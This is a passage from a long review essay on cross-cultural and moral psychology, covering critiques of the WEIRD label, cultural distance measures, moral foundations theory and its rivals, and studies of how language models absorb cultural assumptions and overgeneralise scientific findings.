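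Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in the 1966 data. Most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses. The three groups least affected by the illusion included labourers from a South African gold mine, who were familiar with straight lines. The 1966 researchers had discarded more than half of the participants in some groups, and including all the Zulu participants would have placed that group closer to the Western samples. One tester admitted to an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

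Henrich and co-authors had already objected in 2022 that the study of the Indian children was tiny, used a crude measure and didn't establish how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine out of nine is very unlikely by chance, and that seeing light and shadow is not the same as seeing rooms. Their reply seems stronger than the objections. Culture may still affect vision in other ways, since people in rural Namibia see some patterns quite differently from people in British and American cities. But the illusion is no longer good evidence that culture affects vision. The ultimatum results and Arnett's count don't depend on the illusion.

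### How a sampling problem became two kinds of people

Henrich and colleagues compared industrialised societies with small-scale ones, then Western societies with non-Western ones, then Americans with other Westerners, then educated Americans with other Americans. They warned that this sequence was "only a rhetorical approach" and didn't describe a single scale. They also expected a full count to find many similarities between populations, and listed several, including colour perception.

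The article nonetheless encouraged a stronger reading. It introduces WEIRD people as "a truly unusual group" and describes a divide in reasoning styles between Western nations and nearly everyone else. It cites Hofstede's 1980 book and the review by Oyserman and colleagues as evidence that Westerners see themselves as more independent than other people do, although that review found European Americans no less collectivist than Japanese people. Popular accounts dropped most of the caution. Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?* explained that "African bushmen and tribespeople" were immune to the illusion and that the reason "was, of course, cultural".

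Researchers eventually turned WEIRD into a variable. Many Labs 2, a project that reran 28 psychology experiments in 36 countries, scored each country on each of the five letters, combined the scores and split the countries at the average. Only three of the 28 effects differed reliably between the two groups. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) objected to this method. The split had put Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and had classed a university in the United Arab Emirates as not rich. The group, which includes Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, describes the acronym as a consciousness-raising device that was never meant as a theory.

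WEIRD is a poor variable because its five traits often don't occur together. Japan is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic but not Western, and the Gulf states are rich but not democratic. If Japanese and American people differ on some task, we can't tell from the label which trait is responsible, or whether the cause is something else, such as the market trading that predicted offers in the ultimatum game.

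The label "non-WEIRD" is worse than "WEIRD", because it describes roughly 88% of humanity by what they are not. *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* (Ghai, 2021) argues that people do not divide neatly into these two groups and that the label oversimplifies their lives. An article from the Association for Psychological Science adds that comparisons between the two groups neglect variation within each country. Recruiting more widely may not be enough. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, by Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, argues that the field's theoretical commitments are as WEIRD as its participants.

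### Measuring distance instead

Defenders of the original argument can drop the two halves and measure how far apart any two populations are. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a statistic that biologists use for genetic differences. They treated each World Values Survey question as a location in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. For one question, the distance between two countries is

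distance = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

where H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers, and H_g is the chance that two people from the same country do. The distance is 0 if the answers are distributed identically and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

Suppose 70% of people say yes in one country and 40% in another of the same size. The probability that two people disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 in the first country and 0.48 in the second, so H_g is the average, 0.45. In the combined population 55% say yes, so H_T is 0.495. The distance is 0.045 / 0.495, or about 0.09.

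Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged such distances over all the questions they judged to concern culture, using answers from about 170,000 people in 80 countries. They merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" so that a national habit of choosing extreme answers would not look like a difference in beliefs. Merging answers also hides real differences in how strongly people feel.

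| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

These numbers don't look much like a division between the West and the rest. Brazil and Zambia are closer to the United States than Sweden and Norway are, and Japan is about as far from China as from the United States. Colombia and Sweden are at similar distances from the United States (0.102 and 0.115) but much farther from each other (0.261). The variation inside countries is also large. The average distance between regions of India was 0.11, more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States, while the average between American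 regions was 0.01. The statistic is roughly the share of variation that lies between two countries, so even the Egyptian figure leaves about three quarters of the variation within countries.

The measure is limited because it depends on which questions the survey asks, and it shows how far apart two countries are but not what they disagree about. It is also easy to turn back into a single scale. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* uses distance from the United States as a score of how WEIRD a country is, which would make Norway less WEIRD than Zambia.

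Many Labs 2 had failed to find cultural differences. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues re-analysed its data with a better measure, continuous cultural distance, the effects of culture grew slightly but the conclusions barely changed. However, 39% of the participants were in the United States and 91% of the samples came from countries within a cultural distance of 0.15 from it, so the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences even if they existed.

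### Which humans does a model resemble?

In 2023, AI researchers often said that language models gave "human-like" answers. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined which humans the answers resembled. They asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

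For each nation, they then calculated how strongly its average answers correlated with GPT's. Among the 49 nations with a known cultural distance from the United States, more distant ones resembled GPT less (a correlation of −0.70). The two measures are not fully independent, because the distances came from earlier rounds of the same survey. If GPT answers roughly as Americans do, countries that disagree with Americans will mostly disagree with GPT too. Resemblance to GPT was even more strongly correlated with national income per person (0.85), so GPT may have resembled rich countries in general more than the United States in particular. GPT was also an outlier compared with every nation on some of the main patterns in the data.

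In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked six models how the average person would answer Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire. GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came out closer to the published American scores than to the Chinese ones, even when the researchers asked in Chinese or told the models to answer for China. But GPT-4 was closer to China when asked in English, and GPT-4.1 matched China well when asked in Chinese. The lean toward American scores therefore isn't universal, and it doesn't simply follow the developer's nationality. The previous section's doubts about the questionnaire also apply here, so the exact distances deserve little weight.

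A model can also give answers that resemble those of Westerners and still misjudge what Westerners value. In a study reported by PsyPost, researchers asked several models to estimate the moral concerns of people in many nations. The models consistently overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries, including the United States and Canada. If the models had merely taken Western answers as their standard, they should at least have been accurate about the West.

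### Two opposite errors

A model can treat findings about WEIRD people as findings about everyone. Atari and colleagues found something close to this when they asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". GPT mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working, as people in WEIRD populations tend to do. People in many other places more often mention family and social roles. A model giving advice might make the same error by warning a user that, like most people, they probably overrate their own abilities. This tendency is well documented among Americans, but in East Asian samples it is often absent and sometimes reversed.

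A model can also assume that if Westerners are one way, everyone else must be the opposite. Nothing in the original argument supports this. Americans can be at one end of a range without everyone else being at the other, and the Sursurunga made higher offers than the Americans did. In a related experiment, students in several countries could pay to punish other players in their group. In about half of the samples, many students punished people who had contributed more than they had. Students in the United States, Britain, Australia and China rarely did, so a model that assumed non-Westerners were the opposite of Westerners would have been wrong about the Chinese students.

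Evidence that models make this second error is thinner. The small model that attributed shame and a concern for harmony to a Chinese spouse may be an example, but the researchers had told it to play a nationality. The remedies are in some tension, because telling a model where someone is from could correct the first error and cause the second. When Luther and Brown told the models in English to answer for China, the total distance from China's published scores fell by about 30%. That improvement could come from having an accurate picture of Chinese values or from reversing an American one.

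## Moral foundations theory and its rivals

Moral foundations theory grew out of a complaint similar to the one behind the WEIRD label. Psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s mostly studied how people reason about harm and justice, but many people also treat food, sex, ritual and rank as moral matters. Some Brahmins in India, for example, think it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version of the theory in 2004. Haidt describes it as an attempt to pick the best candidates for the evolved psychological systems on which cultures build their virtues. Unlike Hofstede's dimensions, the foundations are meant to describe individuals as well as groups.

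### Four claims

The theory makes four claims. People are born ready to learn some moral concerns more easily than others. Their culture then strengthens some of these concerns and neglects others. Adults usually judge by quick intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Morality rests on several basic concerns, or foundations, that cannot be reduced to one. Haidt, Jesse Graham and co-authors wrote in 2013 that psychologists would have to abandon the theory if any of these claims proved false.

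The usual foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which many papers call purity. The theorists have never insisted on five. As Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, a concern qualifies as a foundation if people commonly raise it when judging others, feel it automatically and share it across many cultures. It should also show signs of being innate, and an existing evolutionary model should account for it. Critics have still questioned the choice of these five, and the criteria leave a lot to the theorists' judgment.

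Haidt's best-known evidence that intuition comes before reasoning in moral judgment is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Many students called the act wrong, gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as birth defects, and did not change their minds when the interviewer pointed this out. Royzman and colleagues later found that many people don't believe the assurance that no harm will follow. The story is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed, though intuition may well come first.

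### How the questionnaire scores a person

Researchers usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of the questions, respondents rate how relevant something is when they decide whether an act is right or wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with a statement. Here is one question for each foundation, with the last two paraphrased.

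| Foundation | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Relevance | Whether or not someone was cruel |
| Fairness | Relevance | Whether or not some people were treated differently from others |
| Loyalty | Agreement | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Agreement | All children need to learn respect for authority |
| Sanctity | Agreement | Disgusting acts are wrong even when they harm nobody |

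Every answer is a number from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six answers. A respondent who answers the loyalty questions with 4, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 3 scores 3.5. Researchers often average care and fairness into an "individualising" score, because both protect individuals, and the other three into a "binding" score, because they hold groups together.

One hypothetical American scores 4.2 on care, 4.0 on fairness, 2.5 on loyalty, 2.3 on authority and 1.8 on sanctity. The first two average to an individualising score of 4.1, and the last three to a binding score of 2.2. A second hypothetical American scores 3.8, 3.6, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.0 on the same foundations, which gives an individualising score of 3.7 and a binding score of 3.3. Moral foundations researchers would guess that the first is a liberal and the second a conservative, although the second still rates care highest.

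### The finding about liberals and conservatives

That guess comes from the result that made the theory famous. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed, as a first approximation, that liberals build their morality on care and fairness while conservatives use all five foundations. Justice would then make up half of morality for liberals and a fifth for conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) tested the idea in four studies, which measured the considerations people called relevant, the moral statements they agreed with, how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, and the words preachers used in liberal and conservative churches. Liberals consistently favoured care and fairness over the other three foundations, and conservatives drew on all five more evenly.

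Later studies have replicated the result many times. The groups differ in emphasis, though language models tend to exaggerate the difference. The pattern also doesn't hold for all Americans. A meta-analysis cited in *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found correlations close to zero between the foundations and political orientation in Black samples. This research gives an assistant almost no basis for assuming that a Black conservative cares especially about authority.

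*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports an experiment that gives the theory some further support. The researchers argued for nine moral positions using different foundations. Conservatives moved towards a position whichever foundation the argument used, whereas liberals responded only to arguments from care and fairness. After reading only a few sentences, people shifted by about five points on average, which the researchers call small relative to the scale.

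### Are there really five?

If there are five foundations, answers to the 30 questions should fall into five clusters. Researchers test this with a factor model and several measures of fit. One is the comparative fit index,

CFI = 1 − (χ²₅ − df₅) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data, and df (degrees of freedom) is roughly the mismatch expected by chance. The subscript 5 stands for the five-factor model and 0 for a model in which no two questions are related. If the excess mismatch is 10,000 for the unrelated questions and 1,760 for the five factors, the CFI is 0.824. Researchers usually want at least 0.95. They also look at RMSEA, a measure of error that takes the model's complexity into account and should be no more than about 0.06.

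Zakharin and Bates collected results from earlier studies of the five-factor model, including these:

| Sample | People | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| American website volunteers | 26,014 | 0.824 | 0.048 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.829 | 0.063 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | 0.749 | 0.078 |
| South Korean students | 478 | 0.681 | 0.068 |
| Western countries, relevance questions only | 4,971 | 0.940 | 0.050 |
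| Non-Western countries, relevance questions only | 1,997 | 0.940 | 0.060 |

None of these CFI values reaches 0.95, although the American RMSEA is fine. Some defenders reply that the CFI is uninformative here because the questions are only weakly correlated, so a model that assumes no correlations already fits tolerably and leaves little room for improvement. Models with five factors also usually fit better than models with one or two.

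The hardest test came from a survey of about 8,000 people, recruited through universities in 27 countries, who answered a 20-question version. In each of the first nine countries the researchers tried, the statistical model produced a correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the data support. When the researchers pooled those countries, only 10 of the 20 questions were most closely associated with the foundation they were meant to measure. The short version and the fixed order of questions may have made the result worse. But other psychological questionnaires in the same survey held up better across countries.

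Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used Many Labs 2 data from 30 societies, which covered a narrow range of cultures, and sorted the societies into just two groups. A structure can look the same in two large groups and still fail in particular countries. Even the two groups differed in how strongly individual questions reflected the foundations.

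Zakharin and Bates responded to the poor fit by looking for better clusters. Their model has seven foundations, separating loyalty to clan from loyalty to country and purity from sanctity. It also has broader factors, including one for a general left–right tilt. The model fitted well in their British sample and in four others, which included people from the United States, Australia and China. A model with so many parts fits more easily, but its good fit in new samples suggests that the extra parts weren't just noise. Pluralism therefore seems better supported than the particular list of five.

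### The revised questionnaire

Haidt and Graham accepted much of this criticism and helped Atari and colleagues write a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. Its main change is to measure equality and proportionality separately, where the two had been mixed together as fairness. Under equality, for example, it is fair for everybody to end up with the same amount of money, while under proportionality those who work harder should get more.

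Atari and colleagues tested the split between equality and proportionality on 3,902 people in 19 nations. The two kinds of fairness were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.21 and no detectable relation in Belgium. Equality was associated with the political left and proportionality with the right. The split is convincing, and it matters for value inference because "she cares about fairness" could mean that she wants a colleague's bonus shared equally or that she wants the colleague to keep it.

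The new questionnaire is also better for comparing countries, though not for every foundation. Atari and colleagues checked what share of the questions' intercepts (the τ in the earlier equation for measurement invariance) differed between nations, and treated up to 25% as acceptable. The share was 5.3% for care and 24.6% for loyalty, both within the limit, but 39.5% for sanctity. The CFI across nations was 0.896, which they considered good, though it is still below 0.95.

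Despite Japan's reputation for loyalty to the group, the Japanese sample averaged 2.66 for loyalty on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest of the 19 nations. New Zealand was next with 3.22. Japan was also lowest on every other foundation except sanctity, so the Japanese respondents may have avoided high numbers. Subtracting each nation's average across the six foundations removes most of the effect of that habit. Japan's loyalty score is then 0.07 below its own average and Ireland's is 0.04 below its own, which gives no sign that the Japanese attach unusual importance to loyalty.

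The split between individualising foundations (care and fairness) and binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) also failed to generalise. It appears in American data, but in 16 of the 19 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster. A model that learned the American pattern might infer that someone who stresses compassion places little value on authority, which would be unfounded in most of these countries.

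Muslims averaged 3.94 on sanctity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, and these three categories accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores between people. However, most of the Muslims lived in four countries, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from the effect of country.

### Does morality drive politics?

Moral foundations theorists attribute political disagreement to deep moral intuitions. On this account, people become conservative partly because they already care about authority and loyalty. In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested whether people's ideology instead shapes their moral intuitions. They used surveys that had questioned the same people more than once, covering over a thousand Americans in a national election panel, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online work platform.

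The logic of such a test is easiest to see in two equations:

morals₂ = a · morals₁ + b · politics₁ + error

politics₂ = c · politics₁ + d · morals₁ + error

The subscripts mark the earlier and later surveys. If morals drive politics, earlier morals should help predict later politics even after accounting for earlier politics, so d should be large. If politics drives morals, b should be large. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, political ideology predicted the foundations two or three times better than the foundations predicted ideology. In their own summary, Hatemi and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor. They also found that political attitudes were more stable over time than moral foundations.

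An unreliable questionnaire could produce both results. The correlation between two measurements is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose people's morals never change, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5 each time. The two sets of scores will correlate at only 0.5, so morals will look unstable. Politics measured with a reliability of 0.9 will look far more stable. Earlier politics may then also predict later morals, because it carries information about people's morals that the poor questionnaire missed.

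Poor measurement is a realistic worry. A Dutch study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, found a Cronbach's alpha below 0.53 for every foundation on the 20-question version. An earlier study of Australian twins by Smith and colleagues found the foundations neither stable nor heritable, but Haidt argued on his website, The Righteous Mind, that the researchers had improvised such a poor measure for the first survey that they could conclude nothing about stability. Hatemi and colleagues designed a later study partly to answer him, and found no evidence that poor measurement explained the earlier results.

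Other evidence suggests that politics shapes the answers. In an experiment by Ciuk, adding partisan cues to the questions changed how strongly people endorsed them. Some questions, such as the one about pride in one's country's history, are already close to political opinions. In *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues trace the foundations to more basic motives. They link care and fairness to empathy, and the three binding foundations to a wish to reduce uncertainty and threat.

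Moral values and political affiliation probably influence each other. Assuming that the influence runs only from values to politics is risky when inferring a user's values. An assistant might hear that a user votes Republican, conclude that she values authority, and offer this as the deeper reason for her views on schools. If her party shaped her answers about authority, that explanation partly restates her party membership.

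It remains unclear how stable people's moral foundations are over time. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* describes a test that makes people choose between foundations, and suggests repeating the long-term studies with it. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates found that binding scores in American and British samples differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation between the youngest and oldest participants. This may be because people change as they age or because the generations differ.

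Zakharin and Bates (2022) ran two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. The first found heritable differences in two broad factors, corresponding to the individualising and binding groups. This counts against Smith's negative result, but heritability is a poor test of the theory's claim that the foundations are innate, because it measures how far genes explain the differences between people. A trait that nearly everyone is born ready to develop, such as walking on two legs, can have very low heritability.

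### Dyadic morality: everything is harm

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein reject the idea of separate foundations. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm, a dyad in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. These judgments depend on perceived harm, so people can disagree about blasphemy if some see a damaged soul or community and others see nobody hurt.

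The template also works in reverse, so people who feel that something is wrong tend to look for a victim. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) reported that people who had to answer quickly saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, which suggests that they did not invent the victims afterward to defend their verdict. Schein and Gray (2015) found that harm was central to moral judgment for both liberals and conservatives, and argued that earlier research had exaggerated the moral differences between them.

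Defenders of the foundations reply that people judge violations of sanctity differently from harm. Young and Saxe (2011) found that people excuse accidental harm more readily than accidental incest. Gray and Keeney (2015) objected that the stories used to study sanctity tend to be stranger and less serious than those about harm, so researchers may have mistaken the effects of strangeness for a separate foundation. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) count the separate representations they found inside models as support for pluralism, although models could also separate the foundations by the vocabulary associated with each.

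A more basic difficulty is that perceived harm can be defined very broadly. If damage to a nation's honour counts as harm, almost any disapproval can be described as a response to harm. The theory can be tested only if researchers first ask people how much harm they see, then check whether those ratings track their moral judgments better than ratings of disgust or disloyalty do.

### Morality as cooperation

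Oliver Scott Curry starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result for each person depends on what others do. In many such situations everybody can gain by cooperating, but the situations differ. Relatives share genes, partners can cheat, and rivals can waste their strength fighting over food. Curry's theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to these different problems of cooperation. From this, Curry and colleagues predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

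In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for these seven behaviours. They found 962 passages that showed whether people considered one of the behaviours good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

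This is strong evidence that people widely approve of the seven rules. But the researchers did not search as carefully for rules about food or sex, so morality may include other rules. The evidence also doesn't show what people do when two of the rules conflict, for example when a superior orders someone to betray a relative. And if almost everyone approves of all seven, the list is of little use for describing how one person differs from another.

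Curry's criticisms of moral foundations theory follow from his own theory. He argues that moral foundations theory has no principle for generating its foundations, and that it therefore leaves out bravery, groups together concerns that solve different problems, and includes sanctity, which he doesn't consider a distinct part of morality. Defenders can reply that loyalty, authority and fairness are on both lists in some form. They can also cite the Brahmin son, whose community treats a haircut as a moral matter. Curry could answer that shared rituals help hold a group together, but people who follow a rule don't necessarily care about the reason it exists.

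Both theories come with questionnaires, but neither questionnaire reliably predicts what people do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior in Everyday Life?* used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in two of its studies and Curry's questionnaire in the third.

### Three readings of a burned flag

A woman in Ohio tells an assistant that her nephew burned an American flag at a protest. She thinks this was wrong and wants advice on how to talk to him.

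An assistant reasoning from moral foundations theory would attribute a woman's reaction to her nephew burning the flag to loyalty, and perhaps to sanctity. It would infer that she wants him to honour the country, whether or not he hurt anyone. An assistant reasoning from dyadic morality would look for a victim, such as her father, who fought in Vietnam, and infer that she wants her nephew to understand whom he hurt. Under the cooperation theory, the flag is a sign that people will stand by one another, so burning it suggests that he can't be relied on. The assistant would then infer that she wants some assurance that he will do his part.

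These would be three quite different conversations, and her disapproval fits all of them. To tell them apart, the assistant needs a discriminating case, a question to which the theories predict different answers. Some candidates, with the most natural prediction from each theory, are:

| Change to the story | Moral foundations | Dyadic morality | Morality as cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He burned it alone and nobody else will ever know | Still wrong | Less wrong | Less wrong |
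| The veterans who were watching said it didn't bother them | Still wrong | Less wrong | Still wrong |
| He has since joined the local volunteer fire service | Still wrong | Still wrong | Less wrong |

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told people in Brazil and the United States about a woman who privately cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom. Many people condemned this while agreeing that it harmed nobody, as moral foundations theory would predict. Gray could reply that they still perceived some harm. The study also found that whether people moralised such harmless acts depended more on their social class than on their country.

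Even if loyalty is the right reading, the assistant should be careful about what else it infers from it. The MFQ-2 loyalty scale mostly measures patriotism. Its three questions about one's country are strongly related to the loyalty factor, with loadings from 0.70 to 0.83, while the question about loving one's community has a loading of 0.37 and the one about loyalty within a sports team has a loading of 0.10. So if the woman later asks whether to turn down a job in another state to stay near her sister, the assistant can infer little about her preference from her view of the flag.

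## How theories and their criticisms reach a model, and which get used

Most criticisms of these theories are public, so the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes them. The model may still not use them. Its training text may repeat a theory far more often than the objections, and summaries may leave out the theory's own qualifications. A model that can list the objections when asked may also fail to apply them when it gives advice. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, though mostly on other subjects, such as retracted papers and myths about the brain.

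### Counting citations

Citation counts give a rough idea of how often texts mention a theory and its criticisms, but a fair comparison has to use a single index because counts vary a lot between indexes. Newburry (2013), in *Hofstedes Cultural Dimensions*, reported more than 9,000 citations of the two editions of *Culture's Consequences* in Web of Science and more than 33,000 in Google Scholar.

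The 2002 critique by Brendan McSweeney, Hofstede's best-known critic, has been cited about as often as a prominent Hofstede article. Exaly's *Brendan McSweeney* (2024), a citation index page, lists 1,648 citations for the critique. Exaly's *Geert Hofstede publications by year* lists 2,189 for a well-known 1983 article of his and 1,520 for one from 1980.

The imbalance comes from both the book and Hofstede's other work. Rankless' *Geert Hofstede* lists 72,400 citations for all his papers, while Exaly lists 2,846 for all of McSweeney's. Those figures come from different indexes, but a discrepancy like the one Newburry found would explain only a factor of about four, and the gap is a factor of 25. McSweeney is only one of many critics, but the theory is still gaining citations quickly. Beugelsdijk and Welzel estimated in 2018 that 45 publications a day cite Hofstede or Inglehart, according to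 Social Science Space (2021).

These counts leave out most of the text a model learns from, including company websites, training slides and student essays. Such texts probably mention the critics less often than journal articles do. Critics also have to describe a theory to criticize it, so even a critical article adds another document in which "Japan" appears near "collectivist".

### Failed findings lose few citations

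Researchers often keep citing a finding after others have failed to reproduce it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, but they can't establish this from their data.

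Other samples don't show that findings attract extra citations after failing to replicate. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, by von Hippel (2022), followed 98 psychology articles from 2008. A failed replication reduced citations by 5–9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to the Good Science Project's account of the same research, the two groups of findings were still cited about equally seven years later. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimated an average decline of 14% in a larger sample of 228 papers that failed to replicate.

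It is therefore doubtful that unreliable findings are generally more popular, but they seem to lose few citations after a failed replication, even by the 14% estimate. In von Hippel's sample, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Theories are probably harder to correct than single findings, because people can disagree about whether a result counts against a theory.

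Textbooks have a similar problem. Ferguson, Brown and Torres (2018), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, checked 24 introductory psychology textbooks and found many errors, particularly failures to tell students that a field was controversial. Brown and Ferguson later rated how 16 textbooks from 2018 and 18 from 2023 covered eleven problem topics. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, calls the results mixed. Coverage of video game violence improved, coverage of corporal punishment became more one-sided, and more of the newer books left out difficult topics.

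Leaving a topic out of a new textbook protects a student who reads only that book, but it does little for a model also trained on older textbooks, because the new one contains nothing to contradict them. The ratings reflect the judgment of two professors who already thought textbooks covered some of these topics badly. Because the ratings cover subjects like stereotype threat and the Stanford prison experiment, they are also only indirect evidence about how textbooks treat Hofstede.

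### From training text to recall

How often a fact appears in pretraining text affects whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicted recall, starting early in training.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models recognise a fact more readily when the more common name comes before the rarer one. A model may therefore be quite good at naming McSweeney when someone asks who criticised Hofstede. But in the Osaka conversation the main cue is a Japanese city, and Japan has probably appeared in the model's training text alongside "harmony" far more often than alongside a review that found no difference from the United States.

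A prompt may also fail to override what a model has memorised about a common subject. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving the wrong capital for a country. The more common the country, the more likely models were to give the memorised answer, although the effect varied between models.

Capitals are a simple case because nobody disputes them. When documents contradict each other, models tend to favour the correct answer, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are wrong in N different ways, each equally common. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives

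probability of the correct answer = 0.5

probability of each wrong answer = 0.5 / N

With five wrong answers, the correct one gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.1, so the correct answer wins easily even though the model has no preference for truth.

The same arithmetic could favour a contested theory. "The Japanese are collectivist" is a single claim that thousands of documents repeat in nearly the same words. Critics raise many different objections, such as that the IBM samples were small, that the questions don't measure loyalty, and that most of the variation is within countries. Even if critics wrote half of all the text about Hofstede, each objection would be much rarer than the claim. It seems this could happen without anyone planning it or any developer being careless.

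*Truth as a Compression Artifact* also measured the preference in a way that removes this effect. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters still favoured the correct answer 59% of the time, but the smallest models did no better than chance. In larger models, the advantage over the full set of possible errors disappeared when the false answers followed a rule the model could learn. A theory of national culture is more like a rule than random error, since it gives consistent answers about dozens of countries.

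Writing style and agreement with other documents also affect what a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. They trained the model LLaMA-2-7B on both versions and checked which one it gave the higher probability. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel-like version 64% of the time and scientific reports over social media posts 59% of the time, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In another experiment, they attributed the biographies to made-up newspapers. The model favoured the newspaper whose claims about other people agreed with most of the remaining text.

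An academic style might help a theory against what people in Osaka say about themselves on social media, but it shouldn't help against academic critics, who write the same way. The bigger obstacle for the critics is probably that the theory agrees with other text, including travel guides and popular books that describe the Japanese as group-minded. These experiments used a small model and made-up facts, so the size of the effect in a current assistant is unknown.

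### How summaries lose the qualifications

People often know a theory only from summaries, which tend to make stronger claims than the original, as happened with the WEIRD article. Language models now write many summaries, and *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how well such summaries preserve the limits of a finding.

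They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without giving a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or made a recommendation. For example, a hypothetical study might report, "Of the 300 Japanese managers in our survey, 58% preferred group bonuses." A summary might turn this into "Japanese managers prefer group bonuses." This leaves out the percentage, so readers can't tell that 42% preferred something else, and the present tense makes the result sound permanent. The summary might also advise companies to offer Japanese managers group bonuses.

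Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee calculated the rate of overgeneralisation as the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of originals that had one. The rate was 26–73% for the worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B), depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models had the lowest rates, from about zero to 20%.

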